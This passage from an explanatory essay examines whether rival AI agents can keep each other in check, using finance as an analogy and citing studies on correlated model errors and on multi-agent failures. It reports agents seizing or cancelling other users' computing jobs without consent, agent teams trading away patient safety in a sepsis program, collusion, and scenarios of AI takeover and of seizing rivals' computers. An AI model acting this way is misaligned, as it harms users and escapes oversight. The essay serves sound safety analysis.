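| 10 models from different families | Common misconceptions | 0.40 | 2.2 |
| 9 models from 7 companies | Comparing sentences | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 3 models from 3 companies | Forecasting | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| 15 small models | Rough estimates | 0.83 | 1.2 |

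The correlation in the last row drops to about 0.65 with measures less affected by extreme errors, which would make the 15 models equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. The tasks and models differ too much to rank the rows. Still, each group is equivalent to fewer than three independent members, and the correlations of 0.39 and 0.40 are not far from the 0.48 that Ross and colleagues found among trading models.

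Shared errors also limit oversight by a panel of AI judges. The majority of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, no better than the best single judge at 71.8%. If the judges had erred independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. The most similar pair was Claude and Gemini, made by competing companies. The right answers came from a vote of 100 people, so some "errors" may be reasonable disagreements, but on a second task with clearer answers, the panel was still equivalent to only about 2.0 independent judges.

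A correlated panel can still help by flagging items for review. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong. The panel's other 251 errors came on items where at least one judge disagreed. A reliable person reviewing every disagreement would have caught 90% of the panel's errors, but would have had to check 681 of the 1,000 items. The dissenting models could not have replaced that reviewer, because the majority was right in most of the disagreements.

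Choosing models that differ from each other should help more than adding more models. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) found that the best teams on 113 forecasting questions combined accurate models that made different errors. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) compared models that label political texts and found that RoBERTa, an older language model with a different design, shared fewer errors with the other models than they shared with each other.

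All of this evidence concerns factual mistakes. Nobody has measured how likely rival models are to develop the same dangerous goals. Two models could get the same exam question wrong and still behave very differently when they have power over each other.

### Agents that compete for the same resource

Two studies from autumn 2026 tested AI agents in groups. The first, *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), gave each user a separate agent and made the agents share something scarce. The agents were rivals in that one user's gain could be another's loss, but nobody told them to defeat each other. The study compared these groups with a single agent that served all the users.

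In one test, 4 to 16 researchers had overnight jobs that together needed more computing than their shared budget allowed. With Claude Opus 5, separate agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible value, while a single coordinating agent achieved 64%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action also fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen.

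Some agents took resources from their rivals. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 agents and zero for Opus 5 agents. This is some of the best evidence that models from rival developers differ in ways that matter for safety, even if their factual errors overlap. But groups in which agents interfered usually completed more valuable work, which makes it harder to say what counts as a good outcome.

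Communication alone did not solve the problem. In a simulated clinic, agents for urgent patients competed for places in a full calendar. Groups of Opus 5 agents that could not message each other had a success rate of 81%, compared with 70% for groups that could. In a third test, agents edited a shared food order or travel booking. One user had made a specific request, and another user's agent often completed the order before reading the message about it. When the researchers blocked the purchase until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 agents honoured the request in 73% of the runs that had previously failed, compared with 45% when the researchers repeated those runs without the block.

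The best remedy depended on the task. An extra agent that set priorities improved the use of the computing budget, and clear instructions raised the clinic's success rate above the single coordinator's. Paliskara and colleagues warn that agents that meet by chance in a shared workspace may have no leader or common instructions.

Agents can sometimes coordinate without a leader if they receive different information. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), each of nine agents chose one of two resources or waited. A group could finish all eight of its jobs only if at least six agents chose the first resource and at least two chose the second. When each agent received a different number instead of the same one, the total choosing the first resource hardly changed, but the choices were better mixed within groups and more groups finished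 all their jobs. Kohli's varied settings for automated advisers similarly reduced joint selling without requiring the advisers to communicate.

### Agents on the same team

The agents in the second study worked toward a common goal. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In some runs a single agent did the work, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coders, all running on the same model.

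The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient, which was impossible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27 of them. Treating those 27 at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 patients at $500 each costs an average of $1,445. The agents had to give up some safety or some savings, and teams gave up more safety than the single agent did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. With two older models, the gap was only about 1 and 5 points.

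However, capability did not reliably predict the size of the gap. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, when the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for somebody else. They used another model to check the agents' records for whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients or tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often than single agents. Averaged over the models, the single agent's advantage was 24 points, but it shrank to 4 after the researchers controlled for these behaviours. This statistical adjustment does not prove that the behaviours caused the gap, and it explained the news results much less well.

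Asking agents to review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the instructions mentioned safety. The most dependable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one coder responsible for meeting them, with authority to change any part of the program. Similar measures helped teams that wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically doubtful clients. The study covered only Claude models.

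The multipolar-balance argument is about rivals, so failures among teammates do not refute it. A rival has less reason than a teammate does to assume that someone else will look after the joint result, and may profit from exposing a mistake. But the reward has to exist, and Knight Capital's rivals had nothing to gain by warning the firm. In both of the new studies, giving one agent responsibility for the whole outcome often helped, which is closer to LeCun's police force than to a balance among equals.

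### The case against relying on balance

AI safety researchers have raised several objections to the hope that competing AI agents will balance each other. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a hypothetical society that depends on many automated systems, some of which behave well only because good behaviour currently brings them influence. Then a war, cyberattack or natural disaster disrupts a few systems. Their failures expose other systems to conditions that their training did not cover, and those systems fail too, until people can no longer recover control.

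In Christiano's scenario, AI systems can fail together without planning a revolt, because a change in circumstances can alter all their incentives at once. This resembles the forced selling of August 2007, but that market still had healthy investors who could buy. In the scenario, automation has gone so far that nobody outside the failing systems is strong enough to step in.

Andrew Critch describes a slower danger in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). Companies hand more of their management to AI because those that do so outcompete the rest. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, and their production eventually uses up resources that people need to live. This can happen without any single AI seizing power. If one company refuses to take part, a competitor takes its place, so fixing or aligning one system changes little. The quant funds' borrowing race before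 2007 was a milder version of this problem.

Both accounts are scenarios, not forecasts with measured probabilities. The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Lewis Hammond and co-authors, covers a wider range of cases and sorts failures into three types. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together, as in the sepsis teams. In conflict, agents with different goals harm each other or waste shared resources, as in the computing test. In collusion, agents cooperate when people need them to compete, as the self-taught trading programs did. Competition may prevent some collusion while making conflict worse, so a designer cannot assume adding competing agents lowers total risk.

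### Protections that markets have

Traders can profit by correcting a wrong price, and the larger the error, the more they can make. The agents that shared a computing budget were not charged for using it, so low-value jobs could take computing that more important jobs needed. Charging them might have helped, but many harms have no price that a rival can trade on. An AI company that discovers a dangerous flaw in a competitor's agent may gain customers by publicising it, or may stay quiet because its own agent has the same flaw.

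Losing money also limits how much damage a trader can do. Amaranth had to stop when it could no longer meet its margin calls. By contrast, a misaligned agent that takes control of more computers has more resources than it started with, and it may have no creditor who could cut it off.

Markets also have outside authorities that can arrange rescues, as they did for Long-Term Capital. After the Flash Crash, exchanges cancelled trades at the most extreme prices. Money can compensate many victims of a crash, but other AI failures can cause irreversible harm, such as when a program misses a patient's sepsis and she dies.

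Even in markets, a halt works only if it starts in time. In simulations by Wang and Saxena, language-model agents all sold after reading a false headline, but the pause that American exchanges apply to large stocks did not start in any of 300 runs. Automatic halts and loss limits outside the language model did work in these simulations. Agents outside finance run on many companies' computers, so no single exchange could stop them all.

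Wang and Saxena also used their own judgement to rate how dangerous a compromised agent would be in several fields. The table shows their ratings for five fields on four of their six criteria.

| Field | Actions hard to undo | Speed of harm | Effect on other actors | Safety depends on the model alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trading | High | High | High | High |
| Software | Medium | Medium | High | High |
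| Healthcare | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Law | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Payments | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Trading was the only field rated high on all six criteria. Payment systems do better because they limit the size of transactions and check for fraud whatever the agent decides. Hospitals can also block dangerous doses, and a lawyer must sign a court filing. These controls don't require a rival AI, and they keep working even if every model makes the same mistake.

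### Where trading is the harsher test

Many AI systems can share an error without setting off a cascade. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each chose a language model at random, used it to rank applicants for the same job, and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings had been independent. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but anyone the models misjudged was likely to miss out on interviews at many firms.

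However, one firm's rejection did not force another firm to reject the same person, so the multiplier k from the formula for forced selling is zero. The harm is limited to what the shared mistake causes directly, and the firms can correct the mistake by changing models. Judging this case by experience with leveraged funds would exaggerate the danger of sudden collapse.

Cascades can also happen without debt. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) gives the example of an electricity grid run by many AI systems, where one mistake could cause a widespread blackout. Suppose five power lines can each carry 100 units, and the others share the load when one fails. If each line is carrying 70 units, one failure raises the load on the other four to 87.5, and they hold. If each is carrying 85, the load rises to about 106 and all four fail. Spare capacity protects a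 grid much as spare capital protects a market, and a company trying to cut costs has a reason to keep less of either.

### Agents that can bargain or fight

AI agents could also solve problems that traders cannot. They might agree in advance who will respond to an emergency, share evidence quickly or let another agent inspect their work. Such an arrangement could have helped portfolio insurers in 1987, when none of them knew how much the others had to sell. But agents that can make binding agreements can also agree to act against their users, which is why Drexler's designs prevent the systems that check each other from communicating.

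The market comparison is weakest when an agent can attack its rivals directly. Amaranth may have ruined MotherRock by moving the price of gas, but it could not stop Centaurus from trading. An AI agent that could shut down its rivals' computers might leave nobody able to correct it, however different those rivals were or however much they stood to gain from correcting it. Paliskara and colleagues cite news reports of a swarm of OpenAI agents that hijacked a public German wiki in 2026. The incident shows that agents can take over resources that belong to others, though these agents were working together on a security task rather than competing.
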